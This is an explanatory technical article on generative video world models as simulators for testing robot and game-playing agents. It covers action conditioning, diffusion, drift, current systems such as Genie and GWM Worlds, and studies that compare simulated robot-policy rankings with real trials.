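# Generative video world models as human-viewable simulators for agents

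## What a video world model is and what a viewer sees

A video world model is a machine-learning model that predicts what a camera would record next if a robot, a car or a game character took a given series of actions. Since its output is ordinary video, engineers can use it as a simulator. They connect it to the control software they want to test, which responds to the generated frames as though they came from real cameras, and watch what happens. The idea grew out of research on robots and game-playing agents, and recent progress in large video generators has made it practical.

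In a generated clip from Google DeepMind, an open laptop stands in front of a two-armed robot, with a pair of scissors on the keyboard. Told to "close the laptop", the robot brings the lid down on the scissors. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, report that the real robot did the same when they repeated the scene with props. A person watching the clip learns something about the robot, but how much depends on where the pictures came from and what the robot's software was doing with them.

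The robot is an agent, a system that observes a real or simulated world and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the part that turns observations into actions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a policy as a probability distribution, p(actions | observation, instruction), and a video generation model for robots as p(future frames | observation, actions, instruction). The video world model therefore takes the policy's output, the actions, as an input, which engineers call action conditioning. Without it, a generator could produce a convincing video of a robot at work that had no connection to the robot under test. With it, the two models can run in a loop, in which the policy chooses actions based on the latest frames and the video model generates the next frames from those actions. The resulting sequence is called a rollout.

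The term "world model" is broader than "video world model". Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, apply it to any model that predicts how the task-relevant aspects of an environment will change, whether it represents them as pixels, objects, physical variables or learned features. By their definition, the model doesn't have to turn its prediction back into something a camera might have recorded. Even models that produce video mostly compute with latents, which are compressed numerical codes for a frame or a situation, and convert them to pixels at the end.

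### World state, observation and represented state

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state of the world from the frame that shows it and from a model's representation of it. The world state at time t, wₜ, includes the objects present, their properties and relations, and whatever physical quantities govern what happens next. The next state, wₜ₊₁, depends on wₜ and the agent's action aₜ, with some randomness. The observation xₜ is the frame that a camera in configuration πₜ records of wₜ. The represented state sₜ is what a model infers from the frames and actions so far, and it may omit parts of wₜ or get them wrong.

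A frame shows only what is visible from the camera's position, and resolution and compression discard some of that detail. Different world states can therefore produce the same frame. Suppose a camera films an opaque mug from the side. The frame is identical whether the mug is empty or full of cold coffee, but if a robot arm then tips the mug, coffee spills only if it was full. A video model given only the first frame has no way to determine whether the mug is full. It will generate a spill or no spill based on how mugs tended to behave in its training videos, and either clip may look natural.

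More cameras help with this. To reduce the effect of partial observation, Choromanski and colleagues had their model generate four views at once: from above, from the side and from each of the robot's wrists. The view from above would answer the question about the mug, but not about a closed steel flask, because a camera can't measure the weight that an arm would register at once.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish temporal coherence from world consistency, which bears on how far a viewer can trust smooth footage. Generated video has temporal coherence if each frame differs from the next by no more than a small tolerance, so that nothing flickers or jumps. It has world consistency if at least one permissible history of the world, filmed along some camera path, could have produced all of its frames. Neither property guarantees the other. Video of a room whose furniture has moved by the time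 the camera swings back to it can be smooth throughout and still match no possible room. A hard cut in a real film breaks temporal coherence, but the film is still world-consistent.

World consistency is a weaker requirement than accuracy, though. A clip in which the empty mug tips and nothing spills is consistent with a possible world. If the mug on the actual table is full, the clip is inaccurate, but a viewer can't tell this from the frames.

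A tester using a conventional simulator can look up an object's state, because the physics engine stores every object's mass and position and returns them on request. Generated video rarely comes with this kind of access. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 163 papers that build world models and found only 6 with an interface for querying object states or physical parameters while the model runs. With nearly all the others, a viewer who wants to know whether a mug is full has to judge from the picture.

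### Simulated and imagined futures

In the laptop test, the video model was separate from the robot and generated the frames in response to actions from the robot's policy. A rollout made this way is a simulated future. It stands in for the agent's surroundings, and testers can edit, restart or replace it. Many agents also contain their own predictive model, which they use to choose actions. That model's predictions are imagined futures, whether or not anyone sees them as video. Hou and colleagues draw much the same distinction in the robotics literature, between world models coupled to a policy and world models that serve as simulators.

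In a simulated future, the policy chose its actions in response to the frames it received, so a viewer's doubt is mainly about the frames. In an imagined future, the link between the frames and the agent's action is also in doubt, because the prediction is one input to the agent's computation, and the action may depend on it heavily or hardly at all.

Some agents plan without generating frames of the future, so they have no pictures to show a viewer. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tests one such agent, a controller of the same name, on small simulated tasks. An encoder turns the current camera image into a latent of 192 numbers and does the same for an image of the goal. The controller drafts a plan of five blocks of actions, and a predictive model computes the latents that would follow from it. The controller then revises the plan three times to reduce the average squared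 difference between the predicted latents and the goal's, carries out the beginning of the plan, and starts again from a new image.

To make such a plan visible, researchers have to add a decoder, a separate network that learns to turn latents back into images. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs after everything else was finished, and the controller's actions do not depend on it. The decoders in *Valdi* (2026) likewise play no part in training the world model or in planning. Each is trained on data collected with the model whose latents it will decode, so that those latents are not unfamiliar to it. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a decoder to turn a robot arm's predicted features into images. Joint-embedding models have no generative part, because they learn to predict a representation of the future rather than an image of it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language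 for Model-Based Planning* (2026) gives this as the reason for training a decoder to inspect them.

A decoded picture depends on both the model's prediction and the decoder's translation of it into an image, so an error may come from either. To tell which, Bansal and colleagues compare three rows of images: the true frames, the true frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded predictions. Any difference between the first two rows comes from the decoder, and only the remaining error in the third comes from the predictive model.

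On a task in which an agent must pass through a doorway between two rooms, the first two rows agreed closely, so the decoder was accurate. The predictions were good for the first block of actions, but then the imagined agent stalled against the dividing wall while the real one went through the door and finished just inside the target distance. Anyone judging by the imagined frames would have predicted failure. On a second task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, the decoder's images were blurry, and its error on new frames was only 3.7 times smaller than the error from always showing the average image. Bansal and colleagues advise using those images to judge the position of objects and ignoring the texture.

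### From 2018 to interactive generators

Hou and colleagues trace the ideas behind world models to the control theory and cognitive science of the 1960s and 1970s, and robots were already planning with predicted pixels before the current wave of work. The modern line is usually traced to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes an agent with three parts. A vision network compressed each game frame into a latent, a memory network predicted a probability distribution over the next latent given the action taken, and a very small controller chose actions from the current latent and the memory network's internal state. In a car-racing game, the latent held 32 numbers and the controller had 867 adjustable parameters. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. Without the memory network, a controller of the same simple kind scored 632.

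Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called its dream. The task came from the shooter Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. When they put the controller into the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, against the 750 needed to pass. The same network had served as both part of the agent and its training environment, so whether a future is imagined or simulated depends more on how a model is used than on how it is built.

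It worked only after some adjustment, however, and the failures are instructive for anyone who means to judge an agent by generated footage. In early trials the controller found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which the real game does not allow. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted step, and Ha and Schmidhuber varied it:

| Temperature | Average survival in the dream (steps) | Average survival in the real game (steps) |
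|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived in the dream for almost the full 2,100 steps an episode can last. The monsters there never fired, whatever the agent did. In the real game, the controller did slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210 steps.

Two lines of work followed. In one, planning agents came to rely less on images. According to Wang, Cheng and colleagues, PlaNet planned over latents without decoding each one, Dreamer learned its behaviour from imagined sequences of latents, and MuZero searched ahead in games without reconstructing observations at all. In the other, video generators improved, a line that Wang, Deng and colleagues trace through GAIA-1, which modelled driving scenes, and the first Genie, which learned to generate playable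 two-dimensional games from internet video that had no record of the players' inputs.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt. A user can move through it in real time at 24 frames per second, and it stays consistent for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026, with features that include sound and more natural human motion (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The product page for Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes users changing the weather or adding characters in plain language while the world runs. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), which gives the example of a castle that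 has an extra tower when the visitor returns.

### Three questions about the footage

The laptop clip is evidence about the robot only if its frames resemble what the cameras would have recorded. Some failures are easy to spot. In another clip from Choromanski and colleagues, an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. But if scissors slid aside when real ones would have stayed put, the motion would look normal to a viewer and could change the verdict on the robot just as much.

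Clips may be accurate and still not show the situations that would expose a fault. The scissors were in the scene because the testers had deliberately generated scenes with hazards. Faithful rollouts of tidy desks would not have revealed the fault, however many the testers watched. A generator can also leave out a danger that belongs in the scene, as with the Doom monsters that never fired. So it matters whether the footage covers the dangerous cases, and how anyone could check.

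Footage may not reflect the agent's decision basis, meaning the internal information that causes it to choose one action over another. The robot's policy may have failed to detect the scissors, or it may have detected them and given them no weight. The clip would be the same either way, but an engineer would want to repair the two faults differently. Imagined futures are even harder to interpret, because the picture may come from a decoder that has no effect on the agent's actions, as in LePlanner. Watching more footage won't show which information the agent used. Finding out requires experiments that change something inside the agent and check whether its action changes too.

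## How an interactive video generator turns actions into frames

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built a video world model for a two-armed robot that does jobs such as grasping mugs, routing rope and packing boxes. A person can drive the simulated robot from a keyboard, or a policy can drive it. Either way, the loop is the same:

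1. An encoder compresses the starting camera image into a latent, here a small grid with several numbers at each point.
2. The person or policy supplies an action, and the simulator lines it up with the latents of past frames.
3. The simulator adds a latent made of random noise to the end of that history. A second network removes the noise, guided by the history and the actions, and what remains is a prediction of the next frame's latent.
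4. A decoder turns the new latent into a picture, which goes to the person or policy.
5. The new latent joins the history, the oldest one drops out once the history reaches a set length, and the process repeats from step 2.

Only the first picture comes from a real camera. After that, the simulator works from latents it has generated itself.

Only the latent is fed back into the model, so a flaw introduced by the decoder does not directly affect the next prediction. It can do so indirectly, because the policy receives the decoded picture, and a smudge where the mug's handle should be may lead it to choose a different action. LePlanner's decoder could not have this effect because the controller never used its images.

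### Feeding in the action

For a robot arm, an action is a short list of numbers, such as the angle to which each joint should turn. A common way to feed this list into an image network is feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which Wang, Syed and colleagues use in their denoising network. In FiLM, a small network converts the list into a scale γ and a shift β for each feature h in the image network, and the feature becomes γh + β. The action therefore changes the features from which the image network constructs the next frame.

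The network starts with no knowledge of grippers or joints, so it must learn the effect of each command from recordings that pair frames with actions. The variety of those recordings matters. A skilled operator nearly always closes the gripper when it is around a mug. From these recordings alone, a network could learn to show a successful grasp whenever the gripper is near a mug, whatever the command. Random movements break the link between the gripper's position and the command. For a simulated block-pushing task, Wang, Syed and colleagues used a script to generate 10,000 episodes of random interaction.

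Testers can check whether the generator is ignoring an action by generating two clips from the same image and random noise, with only that action changed. If the clips match when the change should have made a difference, the generator is ignoring the action.

### Removing the noise

Most current video generators use diffusion, a method in which a network learns to remove noise. During training, engineers take the latent z of a real frame and add random noise n at a chosen strength σ:

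z(σ) = z + σn

The network receives the noisy latent, the value of σ and any context, such as past frames and actions, and estimates the clean latent. To generate a new frame, the model starts with σ so high that nothing of a picture is present and lowers it in stages. If ẑ is the network's current estimate of the clean latent, one stage, from noise strength σ down to σ′, is

z(σ′) = ẑ + (σ′/σ) · (z(σ) − ẑ)

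If σ′ is half of σ, the result lies halfway between the noisy latent and the estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from this cleaner input, and these steps repeat until σ′ reaches zero and only the estimate is left.

A network trained to predict the next frame in one step, with the smallest average squared error, does best by averaging all the possible futures. For a mug that may or may not be full, that average is a faint, half-transparent spill that no camera would record. Diffusion avoids this by working in stages. The early estimates are still close to an average, but the random noise pushes the process toward one outcome, and each later stage makes that outcome more definite. With different starting noise, the same image and action may produce a spill in one clip and none in the next, so a single rollout shows only one of the futures the model could generate.

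The cost is time. Each stage requires a full pass through a large network, and at 15 frames per second the simulator has 67 milliseconds for everything. If it used 50 stages, each would have to finish in about 1.3 milliseconds. Wang, Syed and colleagues use a consistency model instead, which learns to jump directly from one noise strength to a much lower one:

ẑ(σ′) = F(z(σ); σ, σ′, past latents, actions)

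F is trained on two copies of a recorded sequence, with the same noise added at different strengths, and learns to turn the noisier copy into the cleaner one. For the dynamics network, only the last frame gets the full noise, because that is the frame the network will have to predict. Training includes large jumps between noise levels as well as small ones, so the network needs few jumps to produce a frame. The decoder, like the dynamics network, is a consistency model.

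### One frame at a time

Interactive World Simulator is autoregressive, meaning that it generates each frame from the frames before it. If N is the length of the history it keeps, the probability of a whole rollout is a product of single steps:

p(z₁, …, z_T | z₀, actions) = ∏ₜ p(zₜ | last N latents, last N actions)

Generators designed to produce finished clips often denoise all the frames together, so the middle of a clip can depend on its end as well as its beginning. Engineers call such a model bidirectional. It is unsuitable for testing a policy because it needs every action before it starts, while the policy can't choose its second action until it has received the frame that results from its first action.

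A developer can convert a bidirectional model into an autoregressive one. In *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), the video-generation company Runway describes training a bidirectional model to follow Runway's format for scenes and actions, then training it further until it could generate frame by frame in real time. The conversion also removed the fixed clip length. However, Parker-Holder and Fruchter say autoregressive generation is generally harder than generating an entire video, because inaccuracies accumulate.

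The length of the history is also a trade-off. Interactive World Simulator discards old latents, which keeps the computation per frame constant however long the rollout lasts but loses anything that appeared only in the discarded frames. If the robot looked into the mug only in those frames, the model may later show it as full when it was empty.

Genie 3's visual memory reaches much further back. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say it extends to about one minute, or 1,440 frames at full speed, and that the model has to retrieve the relevant part several times a second as new inputs arrive. In one of their examples, trees beside a building stay the same over 40 seconds as they go in and out of view. Whether objects look the same when they come back into view is a simpler question than what a model retains about them while they are out of view, and whether they can change during that time.

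### Models that keep a 3D scene

In a video-only model, camera movement is one more input to the generator. If a user turns left, the model generates what is probably there, based on its history and training, because it does not store the left side of the room.

Other systems store a 3D representation of the scene. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, and Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs positioned in 3D space. To produce a picture, the software places a virtual camera in the scene and computes what it would record. A tester can therefore pause a rollout at the moment of a grasp and view it from behind the gripper, and the same mug will be in the same place. A video-only model would have to predict the second view, which might not match the first.

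Views can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the original cameras never recorded the back of the mug, the software has to fill it in, and a wrongly predicted movement will look consistent from every side.

An ordinary NeRF or splatting model captures a static scene, but a simulator also needs a rule for how the scene changes when a robot acts on it. Wang, Syed and colleagues describe one approach, Physically Embodied Gaussian Splatting, which combines geometry with physics to make an interactive copy of a real scene. They note that such methods often assume a particular setting, such as a tabletop, whereas their own model needs only ordinary images paired with actions.

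Google makes a similar argument for video. *Project Genie* contrasts Genie 3 with "static 3D snapshots", and Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its worlds far more dynamic and rich than those that depend on an explicit 3D representation, because the model creates them frame by frame. That description is fair for users, but generating the world this way leaves testers without a stored scene.

### How errors grow

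Drift is the gradual departure of a rollout from what would really have happened, or from its own earlier frames. Its arithmetic is simple. Let eₜ be the error after t steps, compared with the real outcome of the same actions. Each new step adds an error of at most ε, and it also starts from a history that is already slightly wrong, which multiplies the existing error by at most L:

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L · eₜ + ε

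If the first frame is accurate, the error is at most ε after one step and ε(1 + L) after two. After T steps it is at most

ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Tε when L is exactly 1. Small differences in L matter a great deal, as these limits show for footage at 24 frames per second:

| Length of rollout | L = 0.99 | L = 1 | L = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds (192 frames) | 85ε | 192ε | 576ε |
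| 1 minute (1,440 frames) | 100ε | 1,440ε | about 167 million ε |

These are worst cases. Actual errors could not grow 167 million-fold, because pixel values have a limited range, and a rollout would stop making sense long before that. The contrast between the columns is more useful than the individual figures. If L is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout. If L is above 1, even a very accurate generator stays usable for a limited number of frames, and halving ε adds only about 70 frames at L = 1.01.

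L depends partly on what is happening in the scene. A marble placed slightly wrong in a bowl rolls to the bottom anyway, so the error shrinks. A block placed slightly wrong on a table stays a few millimetres out of place. If a cup is at the table's edge, the same few millimetres determine whether it falls. Drift is therefore likely to be worst in the situations where a tester most wants to know the outcome.

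The policy also affects L. A policy that reaches for a misplaced block where it now appears may continue much as it would have in reality. Another may respond to a small visual flaw with an action it would never have taken otherwise, and the rollout then follows a completely different course.

In their comparison with earlier models, Wang, Syed and colleagues found that long rollouts decayed in several ways, including accumulated visual artefacts, loss of fine detail and drift in the robot's pose. A viewer would soon notice the artefacts, but could much more easily miss a robot arm that is slightly away from where its commands should have put it. The pose error matters more because it can make a grasp that should fail succeed in the video.

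Genie 4's launch footage shows a third kind of error, in which objects change identity. Popular AI collected examples from viewers, including a castle tower that goes from square to round within about eleven seconds and a motorcyclist who gains a helmet partway through, although Google's prompt specified that he wears none. These are casual observations of selected clips, so they can't establish how often such changes happen, but the motorcycle example shows that stating a detail in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it stays true throughout the video.

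### Training against drift

Much of the problem comes from a mismatch between training and use. The network learns to predict each frame from real recorded frames, but in use it must predict from its own output, which contains flaws absent from the recordings. These flaws may cause a larger error than usual, which makes the input to the next step even less like the training data.

One remedy, used by Wang, Syed and colleagues, is to add small amounts of noise to the past latents during training, so that the network learns to make good predictions from an imperfect history. They consider this essential for stable long rollouts. A related method, Diffusion Forcing, gives each frame in a training sequence its own noise level, so that the network learns to work with histories that are noisy to any degree.

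Another approach is to let the model generate part of a sequence during training and then correct what it generates next. The model then learns from a history containing its own errors, which random noise may not resemble. A mug might disappear from a table or two ropes might fuse together, whereas noise makes the latent fuzzy. This training takes more compute because the model has to generate a rollout before it can learn from it.

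With these methods, Wang, Syed and colleagues obtained rollouts that remained stable for more than ten minutes, or over 9,000 frames. A network that has learned to turn flawed histories into clean frames will tend to pull each frame toward the kinds of scenes in its training data, which keeps the image sharp and the robot intact. But if the mug has moved to the wrong place, a sharp image of it there still resembles the training data, so the network doesn't correct the error. Training against drift can thus remove the blur and distortion that would have alerted a viewer, while leaving some of the errors that caused them.

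Google DeepMind has also added supervision while the model runs. According to Popular AI, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash processes Genie 4's frames as they arrive, plans the next steps of an event and checks whether each one happened. Such a supervisor may detect that a requested storm never arrived, but it works from the same frames a human viewer sees.

### Current systems compared

Four recent systems illustrate the range of what developers offer. The figures in the table are the developers' own.

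| System | Speed and resolution | Continuous session | Input while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 20–24 frames per second, 720p | A few minutes | Navigation; text prompts for events |
| Genie 4 | Real time | About a minute | Keyboard and mouse; text prompts for events, camera and sound |
| GWM Worlds 2 | 24 frames per second, 720p | No preset length | Text actions for any character or the scene; camera movement |
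| Interactive World Simulator | 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card | Over 10 minutes | Robot commands |

Google DeepMind lists Genie 4's session limit as around a minute on its product page, but TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), reported that the model could keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. The older Genie 3 now allows longer sessions than Genie 4, because Google raised its limit from 60 seconds to 3 minutes in November 2026, as overfeed.news reported in *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

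Runway says GWM Worlds 2 can generate video indefinitely, but this only means that the video need not stop, and a scene may drift a long way in an endless session. Wang, Syed and colleagues claim that Interactive World Simulator stays stable for ten minutes. They found its long rollouts more realistic than those of four other models, including NVIDIA's Cosmos, but they tested it on seven robot tasks, while Genie and GWM Worlds 2 have to produce almost any scene a user can describe.

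Google DeepMind lists much the same weaknesses for Genie 3 and Genie 4. Neither can reliably simulate several independent agents interacting, reproduce a real place with perfect accuracy, or render legible text unless the words are in the description of the world. These faults are modest in an entertainment product but serious when testing a delivery robot, because a busy pavement is full of independent agents and a sign the robot should obey may be illegible. According to the product page, Genie 4's visual details and objects also drift more in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around a scene.

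When the purpose is to test an agent, the type of input matters even more than the video's length or sharpness. A robot command specifies only a movement, so the model has to predict the result. If the gripper closes a centimetre too high, for example, the model has to predict that the mug stays on the table. A text action, however, often states the result. In one of Runway's examples, a player "climbs the stairs", and a model that follows instructions well will show the player climbing them. Runway also lets users write the laws of a world, including gravity and collision. No physics engine enforces these laws, and the text guides the generator in the same way as a description of the world's appearance does.

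An agent in Genie 3 can directly perform only a limited set of actions, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Create your own worlds*. Text prompts can add a storm or a new character, but the agent doesn't necessarily make these changes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter kept the agent and simulator separate when they connected SIMA, an agent for virtual worlds, to Genie 3. They gave the goal only to SIMA. Genie 3 received only navigation commands, so it had no instruction to make the agent succeed.

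In Google DeepMind's robotics experiment with Genie 4, a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a multi-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. The video may illustrate the plan well, but it is weak evidence that a robot could carry out the plan, because the captions specify what should happen next and no motor command has to produce it.

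## Testing robot policies inside generated video

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) tests robot policies inside generated video. As in the experiment with SIMA and Genie 3, only the policy receives the task instruction.

Such tests are attractive mainly because they take less human work than real trials. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials. Jeon and colleagues produced 4,186 simulated trials of 30 seconds each with about 100 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips.

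### The closed loop

A test begins with a real or edited photograph from each of the robot's cameras. The policy and the video model then take turns for a set time. The policy receives the latest frames, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. Afterwards, a person or a VLM judge scores the clip. A VLM judge is a vision-language model that receives frames and a question about them and answers in text.

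The joint angles must be calculated because there is no physical robot to measure. Jeon and colleagues start from the angles recorded at the beginning of a real trial and update them using the joint speeds that the policy commands. They then use the angles to calculate the gripper's position, which they pass to the video model. This assumes that the arm always moves as commanded. A real arm that pressed against a table would stop short, and its sensors would report this to the policy, but the calculated angles keep changing as if nothing were in the way.

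Researchers call this a closed loop because the policy responds to the generated frames. In an open-loop test, they replay actions from a recorded trial and compare the generated video with the real one. Many video models do well in open loop but much worse in closed loop, according to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that in closed loop, two video models can also lead the same policy to different actions from the same starting image.

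### Google DeepMind's Veo study

The laptop clip came from a study in which Choromanski and colleagues compared simulated tests with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They further trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on robot recordings so that it could predict frames from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They used the model to test eight checkpoints, or saved versions, of the policy Gemini Robotics On-Device. The policy controls a two-armed robot and plans one second of movement at a time, as 50 successive actions.

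The testers used five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the positions of the objects, the clutter around them and the backdrop. They also reworded the instructions, sometimes with typing errors or in another language. They ran the resulting 80 pairs of scene and instruction both in the simulator and on real robots. Each simulated trial lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure.

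The simulator ranked the eight checkpoints accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. Choromanski and colleagues say their model still simulates contact poorly, particularly with small objects. A grasp that fails in the video but would have held in reality lowers the predicted rate.

### Why a good ranking can come with wrong success rates

Choromanski and colleagues use two statistics to measure agreement. The Pearson correlation equals 1 when predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures mistakes in the ranking and gives more weight to mistakes between policies that are far apart in reality. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, the violation for a pair of policies is

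V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these over all n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) ∑ᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

A score of 0 means a perfect ranking. Suppose a simulator tests three policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
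| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The simulator correctly ranks A first but puts C above B. The real rates of B and C differ by 0.10, so each contributes 0.10, and MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.067. That is a good score, even though the simulator underestimates A and B by 30 percentage points and C by 15, because the formula never compares a policy's predicted rate with its own real rate. The Pearson correlation can also be high when the predicted rates are far from the real ones. If the simulator had halved every real rate, to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, the correlation would be a perfect 1 and MMRV would be 0.

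A little algebra shows when such errors are harmless to the ranking. Let m be the fraction of real successes that the simulator turns into failures, and f the fraction of real failures that it turns into successes. A policy with real success rate R then gets a predicted rate of

P = (1 − m)R + f(1 − R) = f + (1 − m − f)R

If m and f are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, P increases linearly with R, so the predicted rates rank the policies correctly however inaccurate they are. For example, with m = 0.4 and f = 0, policies with real success rates of 60% and 50% have predicted rates of 36% and 30%. But if the weaker policy moves in a way that the video model handles badly, and f rises to 0.5 for that policy alone, its predicted rate becomes 55% and it ranks above the better policy.

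A simulated ranking of policies is reliable if the simulator makes much the same mistakes with every policy. Such a ranking may be enough for an engineer who has eight checkpoints and time to try only two on a robot. But it doesn't show how often the best checkpoint fails, which the engineer needs to know to decide whether it is safe to deploy.

### Edited scenes and what watching them added

Choromanski and colleagues also tested policies in scenes that they had never set up. They described a change in words, and an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, applied it to the picture from the overhead camera. A second version of Veo 2 then generated matching views for the other three cameras. They made four kinds of change:

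- a coloured cloth as the background
- a small soft toy, 8 to 10 centimetres in size, among the objects
- a large soft toy, 25 to 30 centimetres in size
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a pink brush or a toy jeep

To check the predictions, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the background more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The real trials agreed, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86, although the predicted rates were again too low. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it covers only four conditions, and four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would reach 0.86 or more about 7% of the time.

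They also compared five policies under each kind of change. The simulator predicted their relative performance well when the background changed or toys were present. All five did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

The clips also showed how the policy failed. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, and many of the failures with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern. An engineer who saw only the success rate might have tried to improve the robot's grip, but the clip suggests collecting training data with a wider range of named objects. As with the scissors, though, the clip doesn't show what inside the policy caused the error.

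To test safety, Choromanski and colleagues used edited scenes for red teaming, the deliberate search for situations in which a system behaves badly. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to select proposed scenes that contained a hazard, were ambiguous in some way, and required both the picture and the request to judge the safe course. For example, the request might be "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe, or the task might involve a knife that the robot should hold only by the handle. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy.

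In one generated clip, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When the testers recreated the scene with props, the real robot made the same unsafe movement, as it had with the laptop. This is good evidence that the simulator can find real faults before anyone gets hurt. But Choromanski and colleagues describe individual examples and don't report how often a predicted accident failed to happen on the real robot, or how often the robot did something dangerous that the simulator had not predicted.

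### How other simulators compare

RoboArena is a benchmark in which researchers at different sites test policies on real robot arms. Two groups have used its records to check a video simulator. Both took starting images from RoboArena trials, ran eight policies from those images in simulation, and compared the results with the real scores.

Jeon and colleagues obtained a Pearson correlation of 0.989. Their simulator's main weakness is that objects may fall apart or change shape once the gripper touches them. A yes-or-no score would count this as the policy's failure, so they had a VLM judge, GPT-4o, score each clip from 0 to 5 for progress. A clip that breaks down just as the robot makes contact gets 3. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.970 with this scale and 0.922 with a yes-or-no score. The scale makes the comparison fairer, but it also gives credit for reaching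 the right object, so the simulator can rank policies well without predicting whether their grasps would hold.

Chen, Leavitt and colleagues at Runway (2026) tested the company's own simulator, GWM-Robotics, in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*. They collected more than 16,000 human ratings of 1,450 clips and found a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and an MMRV of 0.033. The simulator identified the best and worst policies correctly but swapped some of the six in between. Chen and colleagues call the worst ranking error between any two policies negligible, but MMRV is an average. With eight policies, a value of 0.033 could include a swapped pair whose real scores differ by 0.13. They say they tested rankings, not absolute success rates.

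Jeon and colleagues then edited 175 of the starting images to show places where real tests would be impractical, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which is based on tests in ordinary rooms. This shows that the policies kept roughly the same order when the scenery changed. Nobody ran the robots in a real mine, so the result doesn't show whether the simulator correctly predicted what would happen there. Choromanski and colleagues had stronger evidence for their less exotic edits because they physically rebuilt the scenes.

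Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that success rates in *WorldGym*, one of the earlier systems of this kind, correlate highly with real ones, and that the system preserves the ranking of policies across different versions, sizes and training checkpoints. Like the brush clip, their tests in new scenes exposed a specific fault in current policies, which have trouble telling objects apart by shape.

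Ma and colleagues set a stricter test, because a simulator can predict a policy's success rate correctly while getting individual trials wrong. For instance, it might show ten successes in twenty attempts, but not the same ten that succeeded in reality. The researchers collected 324,000 short segments of generated video from more than 100 teams in a public competition. The segments formed roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete trials, each 20 to 30 segments long. People scored each trial from 0 to 3, mainly on whether it ended the same way as the real trial it was meant to reproduce.

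Some standard measures of video quality were misleading. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45 with the human score, because a video in which nothing moves scores very well on it even though it follows none of the actions. The way the actions enter the model also mattered. In one small model, supplying them through cross-attention, a common method of feeding in text, raised the accuracy of the arm's path only from 0.158 with no actions to 0.162. Accuracy rose to 0.353 when the researchers instead turned the planned movements into image-like maps that line up with the camera views and combined them with the noisy latent. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* likewise attributes poor predictions to architectures that treat actions as a passive condition, and finds the problem even when the training data includes extra failures.

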